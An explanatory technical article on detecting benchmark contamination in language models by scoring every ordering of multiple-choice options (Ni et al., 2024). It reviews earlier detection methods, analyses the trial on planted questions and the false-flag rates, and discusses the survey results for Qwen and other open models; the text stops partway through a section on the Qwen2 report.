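# Detecting benchmark contamination by shuffling answer options (Ni et al., 2024)

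## Background: contaminated benchmarks and how they were detected before September 2024

Benchmark contamination, or leakage, occurs when a benchmark's test questions appear in a language model's training data. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People use its benchmark score to measure how well it handles questions it hasn't seen, but the score no longer measures this if the model can recall the questions from training. Developers rarely publish their training text, so outside researchers look for traces of contamination in the model itself. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni et al., September 2024) proposed looking for one such trace in multiple-choice questions by putting the answer options in every possible order and checking whether the model gives one order an unusually high probability.

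A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of exam-style questions, each with a few labelled options, and an answer key. Ni and colleagues used four such benchmarks.

- MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has 15,908 English questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.
- CMMLU is a Chinese counterpart with 11,528 questions on 67 subjects, some of them specific to China, such as its driving rules.
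- C-Eval, by Huang, Bai and colleagues, has 13,948 Chinese questions on 52 subjects, from middle school to professional exams.
- CMB, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), covers Chinese medical exams and has a test set of 11,200 questions.

The first three always give four options. CMB gives between four and six.

### Log probability

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives "Blood" a probability of 0.01 as the first token, then "is" 0.2, then "red" 0.5, the text has a probability of 0.001. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum called the log probability of the text. Here it is −4.61 − 1.61 − 0.69 = −6.91. If the third token is "blue"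 and the model gives it only 0.005, the log probability drops to −11.51. Values closer to zero mean a more probable text.

Training raises the log probability that a model assigns to its training text, so a surprisingly high value can be a sign that the text was in the training data. But an ordinary sentence such as "Blood is red" would also get a high value from a model that was never trained on that exact sentence. A log probability alone is therefore weak evidence of contamination, and detection methods differ mainly in what they compare it with.

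### How test questions reach the training data

Benchmark builders and model developers both collect text from the web. For MMLU, students collected questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. A developer who scrapes those sites collects the questions even without downloading the benchmark. To reduce this risk, Huang and colleagues built C-Eval mostly from mock exams and small local exams, avoiding the widely copied national ones, and preferred PDF and Word files to plain web pages.

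These precautions seem to have achieved little. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, searched for benchmark questions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the training text for many models. They found 45.8% of C-Eval's 1,346 validation questions and 29.1% of MMLU's test questions there, which they attributed to people sharing and discussing exam questions online. *MACEval* (2025), a proposal for continually renewed evaluations, still cites both figures. Li and colleagues entered each question into a search engine with its correct answer, but without the wrong options, and then checked whether Common Crawl had indexed the matching page. A match means that a crawler could have collected the question, but not necessarily that a particular model trained on it or that the page listed the options in the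 benchmark's order, or at all.

Developers sometimes train on benchmark data deliberately, and this is not always cheating. Many benchmarks come with a training split, a set of questions that developers are allowed to train on. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* that OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on the training splits of GSM8K and MATH, two collections of mathematics problems. They also list Alibaba's Qwen among the model families whose developers mixed supervised data (tasks with their answers) into the first and largest stage of training. CMB has an unusually large training split, with 269,359 questions. Wang and colleagues, who built CMB, drew the test questions at random from the same pool, much of which came from the exam site Medtiku. They removed duplicates, but a developer who scraped Medtiku directly could still have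 collected the test questions.

Outsiders usually can't check a model's training data for benchmark questions. Ni and colleagues note that even LLaMA, Qwen and Yi, whose weights anyone can download, come without their full training data. Researchers are left with gray-box access, which means they have to detect contamination from the model's token probabilities.

The effect of contamination on a score also depends on what the model has seen. It may have seen a question and its options without the answer key, which could easily happen with C-Eval's test split because Huang and colleagues kept its key private. Seeing the key as well is more damaging, since the model can then memorize the question and answer together. This seems to be the more common case on the web. Of the 4,077 MMLU questions that Li and colleagues found there, 3,399 had the answer on the same page. A model may also have seen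 only the exam from which the benchmark took the question, where the text can differ. For instance, when an exam question had more than four options, Huang and colleagues dropped wrong ones at random. *MMLU-CF* (2024), a replacement for MMLU, went further and reworded its questions to keep models from relying on remembered text.

A test based on option order can give evidence only that a model has seen a question and its options, not the answer key. If the options were reordered between the original exam and the benchmark, a test that checks only the published order will usually miss a model that learned from the exam. Ni and colleagues therefore added a second version of the test, which looks for any order that stands out from the rest.

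### Overlap, loss and paraphrase

The oldest method needs the training corpus, so in practice developers apply it to their own models. They look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. According to Li and colleagues, the GPT-3 team counted a test question as contaminated if it shared any 13-gram with the corpus, while Google's PaLM team required 70% of the question's 8-grams to appear there. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a variant that removes spaces and symbols, takes three random 50-character strings from each test question, and searches the training data for any of them. OpenAI acknowledged that small wording changes can hide a real match, that the method also produces false matches, and that it ignores the answers and, in some cases, the options.

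Researchers who don't have access to a model's training corpus can look for contamination by comparing losses. Loss is the negative average log probability per token, and training lowers it. Wei, Zhao and colleagues, who built the Skywork model in 2023, compared a model's loss on a benchmark's test set with its loss on similar questions that the model could not have seen. A clearly lower loss on the test set suggests leakage. However, if the new questions are harder or phrased less conventionally, their loss will be higher for that reason alone, and Xu and colleagues doubted that anyone could find well-matched new questions for every benchmark.

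They had ChatGPT paraphrase each GSM8K and MATH problem three times, keeping the reasoning but changing the wording, and then used two measures of how much better a model did on the original text than on the paraphrases. The first was perplexity, the exponential of the loss, computed on the answer only. (The three-token example above has a loss of 2.30, so its perplexity is 10.) The second was n-gram accuracy, which is how often the model correctly predicts all of the next five or ten tokens when the text is cut at five points. In their worked example, a model got 38.47% of 5-grams right on the original training split and 21.52% on the paraphrases, a relative drop of 44.06%. They computed the same drop for the test split and subtracted it from the training split's drop. A large positive difference suggests that the model has learned the training split better than the test split.

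To check the procedure, Xu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 problems and held back another 1,000. The difference was close to zero before training and rose afterward. They concluded that about half of the 31 existing models they examined may have been trained on benchmark training splits to improve their mathematics, with the Aquila2, InternLM-2 and Qwen series near the top. A Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters completed every sampled 5-gram correctly in 223 GSM8K training problems and 25 MATH test problems.

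As the paper acknowledges, subtracting one split from the other can miss contamination, because if both splits leaked equally, the difference is near zero, just as it is when neither leaked. Testing for exact 5-grams partly addresses this, but the results depend on formatting. Aquila2-34B had accidentally trained on the whole GSM8K test set, yet it scored poorly on n-gram accuracy because it kept predicting "The answer is" where the published file has a row of hash signs. The paraphrases also introduce bias because they come from another language model with its own habits of phrasing, though the subtraction is supposed to cancel that bias.

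### Shuffling a whole dataset

Reordering avoids the paraphrase problem because the shuffled text contains the same words as the original. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses reordering in a statistical test. Benchmark files circulate online with their questions in a fixed order. A model trained on such a file may memorize the order along with the questions, and will then assign the published order a higher log probability than a shuffled one.

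The test rests on an assumption called exchangeability. Write the dataset as questions x₁, …, xₙ. It is exchangeable if every reordering was equally likely to become the published one:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x_π(1), …, x_π(n)) for every permutation π.

If this holds and the model was not trained on the dataset, every order, including the published one, is equally likely to be the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

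The p-value follows by counting. Join all the questions into one long text and compute its log probability. Do the same for m random shuffles. Without contamination, the published order is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it comes in place k + 1 or better is (k + 1)/(m + 1). If k shuffles turn out more probable than the published order, then

p = (k + 1)/(m + 1).

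If two of 99 shuffles score higher than the published order, p is 3/100. A researcher who calls a dataset contaminated whenever p is at most 0.05 will be wrong about a clean model at most 5% of the time. None of the methods described so far guarantees a limit on this error rate.

This basic version needs a lot of computation, because p can never fall below 1/(m + 1) and very strong evidence would take billions of shuffles. It also requires the published order to be more probable than nearly all the shuffles, even though a model may favour some shuffles for unrelated reasons, such as duplicate questions landing side by side. Oren and colleagues therefore cut the dataset into consecutive blocks, called shards, and shuffled only within each. For every shard, they subtracted the average log probability of the shuffles from that of the published order. They then used a one-sided t-test to check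 whether the mean difference was above zero.

Oren et al. (2023) tried their method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they trained from scratch on data containing ten test sets. The seven sets included ten or more times all had p-values below 10⁻¹⁰, while the three included once went undetected, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. A further run put the detection threshold at about four copies. They found little evidence of contamination in public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B. Outside MMLU, the only low p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on the science benchmark ARC, and they warned that it would be only marginally significant after correcting for the number of tests.

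MMLU was harder to test. Its 57 subjects are separate files, and the test flagged 14 of them on GPT-2 or BioMedLM. Neither model can have seen MMLU, because GPT-2 is older than the benchmark and BioMedLM was trained only on biomedical papers. Oren and colleagues suspected that the examples in those 14 files were not exchangeable, as the test requires, and dropped the files. Combining the remaining 43 gave p-values of 0.014 for Llama 2 and 0.011 for Mistral, which they presented as heuristic evidence of mild contamination, not proof. This assumption therefore probably failed in a quarter of MMLU's files, and they needed models with known training histories to discover it.

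The verdict also applies to the dataset as a whole, so a small p-value does not identify which questions leaked. A model trained on the questions individually, from scattered exam sites, would pass the test because its training data did not contain them in the benchmark's order. Ni and colleagues instead shuffle the options within each question, which lets them give a verdict for each one.

### Shuffled options: accuracy and text probability

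Other researchers were shuffling options at about the same time for a different purpose. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja et al., 2024) tested ten models on MMLU with the answer texts shuffled among the fixed labels A to D. Its main measure is the share of questions a model answers correctly in both the original and a shuffled version, averaged over two shuffles. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 80.3% on the original test and 75.3% on this measure, and Gemma 7B Instruct scored 51.7% and 38.0%.

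These drops are easy to overinterpret. The new measure counts a question only if the model answers it correctly both times, so the score cannot exceed the original accuracy. A model that guessed at random would drop from 25% to about 6%. The measure captures inconsistency, which may come from lucky guesses or a bias toward certain letters as well as from a memorized answer key.

Accuracy also differs from the quantity that Ni and colleagues use. To score accuracy on MMLU, the evaluator shows the model a question with its options, adds "Answer:", and takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token. Ni and colleagues compute the log probability of the question and options as text, once for each order of the options, without asking for an answer. Either measure can suggest contamination when the other does not. A model that memorized a C-Eval question without its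 answer may strongly favour the published order and still answer wrongly. Shuffling will also lower the accuracy of a model with a bias towards "A", even on questions it has never seen.

Gupta and colleagues report that more than 95% of MMLU presents its options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. That share is hard to believe for the whole benchmark, because many questions offer plain words with no natural sequence (ligaments, muscle, blood, cartilage). But the observation holds for numbers and dates. A model can give "0, 1, 2, 3" a higher probability than "2, 0, 3, 1" without having seen the question, so the option orders are not exchangeable for such questions.

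## September 2024: the shuffling test and its trial on planted questions

Three of the paper's seven authors work at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the others at universities in Shenzhen and Zhejiang. Ni and colleagues based their test on the assumption that the options of a multiple-choice question usually have no natural order. If so, a model that has never seen the question should assign similar log probabilities to different orderings of its options. The September 2024 version of the paper described the method as suitable for "black-box" models. The April 2025 version, in the AAAI conference proceedings, uses the more accurate term "gray-box".

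The paper contains two tests. The original-order test checks whether the benchmark's own option order is the most probable, and the outlier test checks whether any order is far more probable than the rest.

### The original-order test

The paper's running example is the question "All of the following are examples of connective tissue EXCEPT", with the options ligaments, muscle, blood and cartilage. The test has three steps.

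1. Write out the question with its options in every possible order. The labels A, B, C and D stay where they are and only the answer texts move, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 versions.
2. Compute the model's log probability for each version, with the question and options as one text.
3. Flag the question as leaked if the published order (ligaments, muscle, blood, cartilage) has the highest of the 24 values.

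The size of the lead doesn't matter. A published order that wins by 0.01 gets the same verdict as one that wins by 10.

The log probability of each version splits into two parts:

log p(question and options) = log p(question) + log p(options | question).

The first part is the same in all 24 versions, because the question comes first and its wording never changes, so only the second part can affect which order scores highest. A model that memorized the question from a page that didn't list the options may therefore not be flagged.

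The test doesn't use the answer key either. The sample input for the team's code, which Ecosyste.ms' *Benchmark-leakage-detection* (2024) reproduces, contains a question and its options but has no field for the answer. A flag is therefore not evidence that the model knows the right answer, which is muscle in this example.

If the options are exchangeable, the test has a 1/24 (4.2%) chance of flagging a question that the model has never seen. The counting formula of Oren and colleagues gives the same figure as a p-value when the published order beats all 23 alternatives. A flag on a single question is modest evidence, but over a whole benchmark, a researcher can compare the share of flagged questions with 4.2%, or with 1/120 (0.8%) if the questions have five options.

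The main drawback is the amount of computation required. A question with n options has n! orders, and the model has to score every one. MMLU's 15,908 four-option questions require 381,792 scorings, and each five-option CMB question requires 120. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, considered this too much computation and developed variants that need less. The problem is worst for newer benchmarks with more options, such as MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Its questions have up to ten options, which can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

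### The outlier test

The original-order test usually misses a question that the model learned with its options in another order, whether the benchmark's builders reordered them or the model's developers shuffled them while preparing the training data. The outlier test therefore does not depend on which order was published. It uses the same 24 log probabilities and flags the question if the highest is far enough above the others. Ni and colleagues give the example of a question about which of four meteor showers moonlight would disturb most in 2022. For Qwen2-7B, a model from Alibaba, the published order did not have the highest log probability, so the original-order test did not flag the question. The 19th of the 24 orders had the highest, by a wide enough margin for the outlier test to flag it. Nobody outside Alibaba knows whether the model had trained on the question in that order, so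 the example shows how the two tests can disagree but not which was right.

This problem is harder than the first because one of the 24 orders always has the highest value, whether or not the model has seen the question. Ranking first is therefore no longer evidence of contamination. The test has to rely on how far the highest value is above the others, and someone has to decide how large a gap is suspicious.

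Ni and colleagues measure the gap with an isolation forest, a general method for finding outliers. Random cuts isolate an unusual value more quickly than an ordinary one. To examine one of the 24 log probabilities, the algorithm picks a random point between the lowest and highest values and discards all values on the opposite side of that point from the one being examined. It repeats this with the remaining values until only the examined one is left, and counts the cuts. scikit-learn's *IsolationForest*, a widely used implementation, averages the counts over 100 random sequences of cuts by default. A low average indicates an outlier.

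For a plain list of numbers, it's possible to calculate the average without any random cuts. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the formula. Sort the values so that x₁ < x₂ < … < x₂₄. The expected number of cuts for the highest one is then

h = Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁) / (x₂₄ − xⱼ₋₁), summed over j = 2, …, 24.

Each gap between neighbouring values contributes its width divided by the distance from its lower end to the top value. Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, compare this ratio to the apparent size of the gap as seen from the top value. The gap directly below the top value always contributes 1, while the others contribute less as the top value moves away from them.

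If the 24 values are evenly spaced, the formula gives 3.7 cuts for the highest value and 6.1 for a value in the middle. If the highest value then moves up until the gap below it is four times as wide as the others, its number of cuts falls to 2.8.

The algorithm converts the number of cuts into a score, 2^(−h/c), where c depends only on how many values there are and is 5.55 for 24 values. Ni and colleagues don't name their software, but thresholds like −0.20 fit scikit-learn's scale, which subtracts this score from 0.5 so that outliers come out negative. On that scale, the top value scores about −0.13 when the spacing is even, −0.19 when the gap below it is three times as wide as the others, and −0.21 when it is four times as wide. In this idealized case, a threshold of −0.20 therefore flags a question once the gap is between three and four times the normal spacing. (These figures ignore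 scikit-learn's limit of five cuts for a list this short, after which it estimates the remainder.)

Isolation forests have a known bias towards flagging values at either end of a list, because these are easier to cut off than values in the middle, as the 3.7 and 6.1 cuts above suggest. Zheng and colleagues drew sets of 20 values from a uniform distribution, so that none was an outlier by design. The forest still isolated values at the ends quickly enough to count as anomalies, including some that weren't far from their neighbours. The highest log probability is always at the end of the list, so the outlier test is likely to raise false alarms unless the threshold is strict.

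It can also miss a question that the model has seen in two orders, for example once in the original exam and once in the benchmark. Both memorized orders will have high values, so each makes the other look less isolated. If the second-highest value is one normal spacing below the highest, and the third is four normal spacings below the second, the highest value takes 3.4 cuts to isolate and scores −0.16, which does not reach the −0.20 threshold for a flag.

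### The trial on planted questions

To check the tests, Ni and colleagues needed questions they knew a model had trained on. They picked 1,000 MMLU questions at random and continued the training of LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 500 of them. They then ran both tests on all 1,000 questions. A correct test would label only the 500 planted questions as leaked. They did the same with CMMLU questions and Qwen2-7B, and reported results for both models after 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 passes through the planted questions.

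Accuracy in this trial is the share of the 1,000 verdicts that were right, not the share of questions the model answered correctly. Random guessing would give 50%. On MMLU, the original-order test was 71.0% accurate after one pass, 88.6% after five and 90.9% after ten. On CMMLU, it was 60.3% accurate after one pass, 96.6% after five and 97.4% after ten.

The outlier test did much worse. With the threshold at −0.20, the strictest of the three that Ni and colleagues tried, its accuracy after one pass was 51.4% on MMLU and 49.5% on CMMLU, about the same as random guessing. After ten passes, it rose to 80.3% and 84.8%. They call these results "passable" for a challenging scenario, which seems fair for ten passes but generous for one.

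How these passes compare with real contamination is uncertain. The paper doesn't give the learning rate, which controls how strongly each pass changes the model, so one pass may leave a stronger or weaker trace than one copy of a question on a web page. The trial also measured memory soon after the model had trained on the planted questions. In ordinary training, a model may encounter a question early and have time to forget it while training on an enormous amount of other text. Popular exam questions can appear on many pages, though.

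### How often the tests flag questions that nobody planted

A test can miss a planted question or flag one that wasn't planted, and accuracy combines both errors. The second error matters more when an outsider uses the test to accuse a model of contamination. Ni and colleagues don't report how often it occurred, but their tables contain enough information to calculate it.

Take the original-order test on MMLU after one pass. Its recall, the share of planted questions that it flagged, was 0.620, so it flagged 310 of the 500. Its accuracy of 0.710 means that 710 of the 1,000 verdicts were right. Since 310 of these were planted questions, the other 400 must be unplanted questions that the test correctly left alone. That leaves 100 unplanted questions with a flag, and 100/500 is 20.0%. In general,

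false-flag rate = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy,

because the two halves of the sample are the same size. The paper's precision figures, which give the share of flags that were right, provide a check. Here 310 of 410 flags were right, or 0.756, and the paper has 0.760.

A "false" flag in this calculation only means that Ni and colleagues hadn't planted the question. They couldn't rule out that Meta or Alibaba had trained on it earlier.

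The table gives the results of the same calculation for both tests, next to the recall from the paper.

| Test | Passes | MMLU, LLaMA2-7B: planted questions flagged | MMLU, LLaMA2-7B: unplanted questions flagged | CMMLU, Qwen2-7B: planted questions flagged | CMMLU, Qwen2-7B: unplanted questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original-order | 1 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 26.2% | 5.6% |
| Original-order | 2 | 76.0% | 18.0% | 53.8% | 4.8% |
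| Original-order | 3 | 93.4% | 18.4% | 82.4% | 4.8% |
| Original-order | 5 | 94.8% | 17.6% | 97.8% | 4.6% |
| Original-order | 10 | 97.2% | 15.4% | 100.0% | 5.2% |
| Outlier (−0.20) | 1 | 29.4% | 26.6% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Outlier (−0.20) | 2 | 38.0% | 24.0% | 28.4% | 18.8% |
| Outlier (−0.20) | 3 | 59.8% | 29.6% | 53.6% | 18.6% |
| Outlier (−0.20) | 5 | 76.8% | 28.6% | 85.6% | 22.2% |
| Outlier (−0.20) | 10 | 87.0% | 26.4% | 91.8% | 22.2% |

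On CMMLU, the original-order test flagged about as many unplanted questions as expected under exchangeability. At a rate of 1 in 24, it should flag about 21 of 500 unseen questions, and random variation would usually keep the number between 12 and 30. It flagged between 23 and 28. On MMLU, it flagged between 77 and 100 unplanted questions, which is roughly four to five times the expected number and too many to be explained by chance.

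The false-flag rates also affect the comparison between models after one pass. The test caught 62.0% of the planted questions on MMLU, where the model was LLaMA2-7B, and 26.2% on CMMLU. Some of those questions might have been flagged even before the planting, but Ni and colleagues give no results from that stage. If LLaMA2-7B already favoured the published order on about 20% of MMLU questions, the pass added about 42 percentage points, compared with about 21 on CMMLU. LLaMA2-7B still appears to have memorized more than the model tested on CMMLU, but the gap is smaller than in the raw figures.

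The outlier test has no fixed chance rate like 1/24, because the expected number of flags depends on the threshold and on how the 24 values are spread. It flagged 24% to 30% of unplanted questions on MMLU and 16% to 22% on CMMLU. After one pass, it flagged planted and unplanted questions at nearly the same rate, so its results were almost useless for telling whether the model had trained on a question.

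Loosening the threshold doesn't help. At −0.15, the outlier test flagged 63.2% of planted MMLU questions after one pass, but also 61.4% of unplanted ones. On CMMLU, both figures were 47.4%. Ni and colleagues nevertheless suggest adjusting the threshold when a model has trained on the data only a few times, perhaps because the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) improves. On MMLU, it rose from 0.376 at −0.20 to 0.562 at −0.15. But in a sample where half the questions are planted, a test that flagged every question would have an F1 score of 0.667.

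The equal split also inflates the precision figures. After ten passes on MMLU, 86.3% of the original-order test's flags were correct. If only 100 of the 1,000 questions had been planted, the same recall and false-flag rate would produce about 97 correct flags and 139 false ones, and precision would fall to 41%.

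## The 2024 survey of 35 open models and what its flags can mean

After the trial, Ni and colleagues ran both tests on 35 open models and four benchmarks, and published the share of questions each test flagged. Newer models have since replaced all 35, so the rankings are out of date, but they still show what the tests produce when nobody outside the developer knows which questions a model has seen.

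The leaderboards rank the models by the outlier test, with a threshold of −0.20 for the three four-option benchmarks and −0.25 for CMB. This makes the rankings less reliable, because the test flagged 16% to 30% of the unplanted questions at −0.20 in the trial.

### Results by benchmark

The table lists the models with the most flags under the outlier test. The number in a model's name gives its size in billions of parameters.

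| Benchmark | Chance rate of the original-order test | Most flags under the outlier test, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.2% | Qwen2-72B, Qwen1.5-110B, Yi-34B, Yi1.5-9B, Yi1.5-6B |
| CMMLU | 4.2% | The Qwen family |
| C-Eval | 4.2% | Qwen1.5-110B, Qwen2-72B, Qwen1.5-32B, Qwen1.5-14B, Qwen2-7B |
| CMB | 0.8% (five options) | Qwen2-72B, Qwen1.5-110B, Qwen1.5-32B, Qwen1.5-14B, Qwen2-7B |

The gaps between models on MMLU were small, and Ni and colleagues took the overall level as a sign of serious leakage. In 2025, Hidayat and colleagues used a different test and also found more leakage on MMLU than on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. They attributed the difference to MMLU's wide use, but their test is worse at detecting leakage when the options are long, which may explain part of the difference.

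On CMMLU, the original-order test flagged about 4% of questions, the chance rate, for nearly every model. The outlier test flagged considerably more, especially for Qwen. On C-Eval, the top five were all Qwen models.

The most striking result was on CMB, where the original-order test flagged 42% of the questions for Qwen2-72B. That is about 4,700 questions if the team ran the full test set of 11,200, whereas chance alone would produce about 93 flags if every question had five options. According to Ni and colleagues, the rates for the Qwen family were almost ten times those of other models.

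GLM4-9B and MiniCPM3-4B, two smaller Chinese models, had the lowest rates on MMLU, CMMLU and C-Eval, and low rates on CMB. A low rate did not necessarily mean a low score. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives MMLU scores of 72.4% for the chat version of GLM-4-9B and 70.5% for the chat version of Qwen2-7B.

### Whether the builders reordered the options

To explain the CMMLU result, Ni and colleagues suggested that either the benchmark's builders had shuffled the options after collecting the questions or the models' developers had done so while preparing the training data. Only the outlier test would then detect a memorized question.

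*CMMLU* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) doesn't report shuffling answer options. It describes paying four annotators to collect questions by hand, which took about 250 hours. They looked for mock exams, quiz-show questions and material that wasn't publicly available, and more than 80% of the data came from PDF files. The team sorted each question's options only to check for overlap with other benchmarks, and found 74 questions that were also in C-Eval and 158 that were also in M3KE, another Chinese benchmark.

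The results offer some support for the idea that CMMLU's builders shuffled the answer options. If the published options often followed a natural order, such as ascending numbers, the original-order test would flag more than 4.2% of questions even for an unexposed model. A shuffle by the builders would remove this effect, but a shuffle by a model's developers would not, because the published order would stay the same. One sample question in the CMMLU paper lists vitamins in the order A, D, B, C, which looks like the result of a shuffle, though a single question is weak evidence. It's also possible that few CMMLU questions had a natural order to begin with.

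The high outlier rates are harder to interpret because the outlier test also flagged many unplanted CMMLU questions in the trial. Qwen2-7B may have seen those questions in another order, or the test may flag that many even without contamination. Stronger preferences alone can't explain why Qwen's rates are higher than other models'. The isolation forest responds only to the relative sizes of the gaps between log probabilities, so doubling every gap would not change the result. Qwen's top log probability must therefore be further from the rest, relative to the gaps among them. Memory of another order could cause this, but so could a better sense of which order reads naturally.

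There is fairly strong evidence that Huang and colleagues didn't shuffle the options of every C-Eval question. They don't mention reordering the options they kept, and they report that A is the correct answer to only 22.9% of questions. If they had shuffled the options of all 13,948 questions at random, this share would almost certainly have fallen between 24% and 26%. They tested three chat models on five random option orders, but they did this to measure the models' bias toward particular positions, and it didn't change the published benchmark.

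### Natural option orders

Other benchmarks besides MMLU also have questions whose options follow a natural order. In the C-Eval paper, one sample question lists 1/2, 1, 3/2 and 5/2, and another lists four memory addresses from lowest to highest. "All of the above" nearly always comes last. If a model has learned only that convention, the published order is one of six that fit it, so its chance of ranking first rises from 1 in 24 to 1 in 6.

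This could explain why the original-order test flagged about 18% of unplanted MMLU questions in the trial. Suppose LLaMA2-7B always gave the highest probability to the natural order when a question had one, and to the published order only at the chance rate when it didn't. About 14% of MMLU questions would then need a natural order to produce an 18% false-flag rate. If the model preferred the natural order only half the time, about 30% would need one. Both figures are well below Gupta and colleagues' doubtful estimate of more than 95%, so the explanation doesn't depend on that estimate.

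Other research supports the idea indirectly. *HARP* (Yue, Madaan et al., 2024), a benchmark of US mathematics competition problems, shuffled the options to test a model's consistency, except in questions with "All of the above" or "None of the above". These options evidently have a usual place. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) found that many of its 13 models scored highest on MMLU-Pro with the options in the published order, and that even small changes in the position of the right answer caused large drops. The paper attributed this to positional bias, but memorized questions could produce the same pattern. It also measured accuracy, not the probability of the question text.

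The other likely explanation for the excess is that Meta had already trained LLaMA2-7B on some of the unplanted questions. Many MMLU questions appear in Common Crawl, and Oren and colleagues found weak evidence of contamination in Llama 2, both of which fit this explanation. Both explanations could be partly right. Running the test on a model older than MMLU, such as GPT-2, would have helped to tell them apart, although some of the exam questions may already have been online when OpenAI trained it.

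The natural-order explanation fits the small gaps between models on MMLU particularly well. The order of the options is a property of the benchmark, so it should raise the rates of all competent models by similar amounts. Contamination would produce similar rates only if the developers had collected mostly the same web pages, which is possible because many used Common Crawl.

### From flagged questions to seen questions

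A researcher who knows the test's recall and false-flag rate can use the share of flagged questions to estimate the share that a model has seen. Let c be the share of questions the model has seen, r the recall and f the false-flag rate. Flags come from both groups of questions, so

observed = c × r + (1 − c) × f.

Solving for c gives

c = (observed − f) / (r − f).

If the original-order test flags 25% of a benchmark's questions and has a recall of 0.95, about what it reached on MMLU after five passes, the estimated share of questions the model has seen depends on the false-positive rate f. With f at the chance rate of 4.2%, the estimate is (0.25 − 0.042) / (0.95 − 0.042), or 23%. With f at 18%, roughly the rate for unplanted MMLU questions in the trial, it is (0.25 − 0.18) / (0.95 − 0.18), or 9%.

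The right value of f depends on what caused the excess in the trial. If LLaMA2-7B had no earlier exposure and preferred natural orders, f should be 18% for models with a similar preference. If all of the excess came from earlier exposure, those flags were correct, and f should be 4.2%. The same 25% of flags can mean that the model has seen less than a tenth of the benchmark if f is 18%, or nearly a quarter if f is 4.2%.

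Recall is also uncertain, because it depends on how often a model saw the questions and how well it remembers them. After a single pass, recall on MMLU was only 0.62. With that recall, the two estimates rise to 36% and 16%.

The leaderboard measures a mixture of exposure to the benchmark and memory of it, which matters when comparing models of different sizes. Ni and colleagues noticed that larger models tended to have higher flag rates, and suggested that these models train on more data and memorize it more firmly. If a 72-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model saw the same questions, the larger one would probably still get more flags because its recall is higher. MiniCPM3-4B's low rates may likewise partly reflect its small size.

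### Qwen's lead on CMB

Neither natural orders nor model size easily explains the result on CMB. All the models were tested on the same questions, so a preference for natural orders should also have raised the rates of other models fluent in Chinese, but their rates were only about a tenth of Qwen's. The top five under the outlier test included Qwen2-7B but not the much larger Yi-34B.

The correction also makes little difference here. With a recall of 0.95 and a false-flag rate of 0.8%, the 42% of questions flagged for Qwen2-72B implies that it was trained on about 44% of them. Raising the false-flag rate to 4.2%, close to the rate for other models, gives 42%. These estimates are rough because the recall value comes from other models and benchmarks. But recall can't have been much below 0.42, because then fewer than 42% of the questions would have been flagged even if the model had been trained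 on all of them. In the trial, Qwen2-7B's recall on CMMLU was only 0.26 after one pass and 0.54 after two. Qwen2-72B memorizes better, but its result still suggests that it was either trained on many of the questions more than once or retained them unusually well.

A flagged model may have seen the questions outside the benchmark. Wang and colleagues built CMB from public qualification exams and coursework exercises. They corrected scanning errors against the original documents and deleted questions that Medtiku users had reported as faulty, but they don't mention reordering the options. If CMB kept the original order, a model trained on Medtiku or another copy of the exams would assign a higher probability to that order, just as a model trained on CMB would.

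Such copies were available, as *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023) shows. It describes another medical benchmark, whose builders collected past questions from China's physician licensing exam online and matched them with explanations from exam-preparation platforms. Training on CMB's official training split is a less likely cause, because it should raise a model's general ability on medical questions but would not normally reveal the option order of the different questions in the test set.

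Wang and colleagues had already tested an earlier generation of Chinese models. Qwen-72B-Chat answered 74.4% of CMB's exam questions correctly, compared with 59.5% for GPT-4, but on 74 clinical cases with open-ended questions it scored 4.55 out of 5 and GPT-4 scored 4.67. Wang and colleagues suspected that developers had trained most of the Chinese models specifically for multiple-choice questions, and they raised the possibility of leakage for Yi-6B, which beat GPT-4 on the exam despite its small size. The clinical comparison is weaker evidence because GPT-4 graded the answers, including its own. Still, heavy training on exam questions would fit both the scores and the later flags.

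In their code repository's notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, Ni and colleagues use "leakage" to mean only that test data is in the training data, whether or not anyone put it there deliberately, so they did not accuse Alibaba of cheating. They add that developers don't usually remove CMB questions from their training data, because CMB is a specialist medical benchmark. This makes accidental contamination plausible, but it applies to all developers, so it doesn't explain why Qwen's rate was so much higher. Alibaba may have collected more Chinese exam material than its competitors.

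### The Qwen developers' own analysis

The Qwen team published a contamination analysis in the *Qwen2 Technical Report* in July 2024, two months before the survey. The team first tried to remove test questions from the training data. It looked for shared n-grams and also compared texts by their longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It removed a training text if this series had at least 13 tokens and covered at least 60% of the shorter text.

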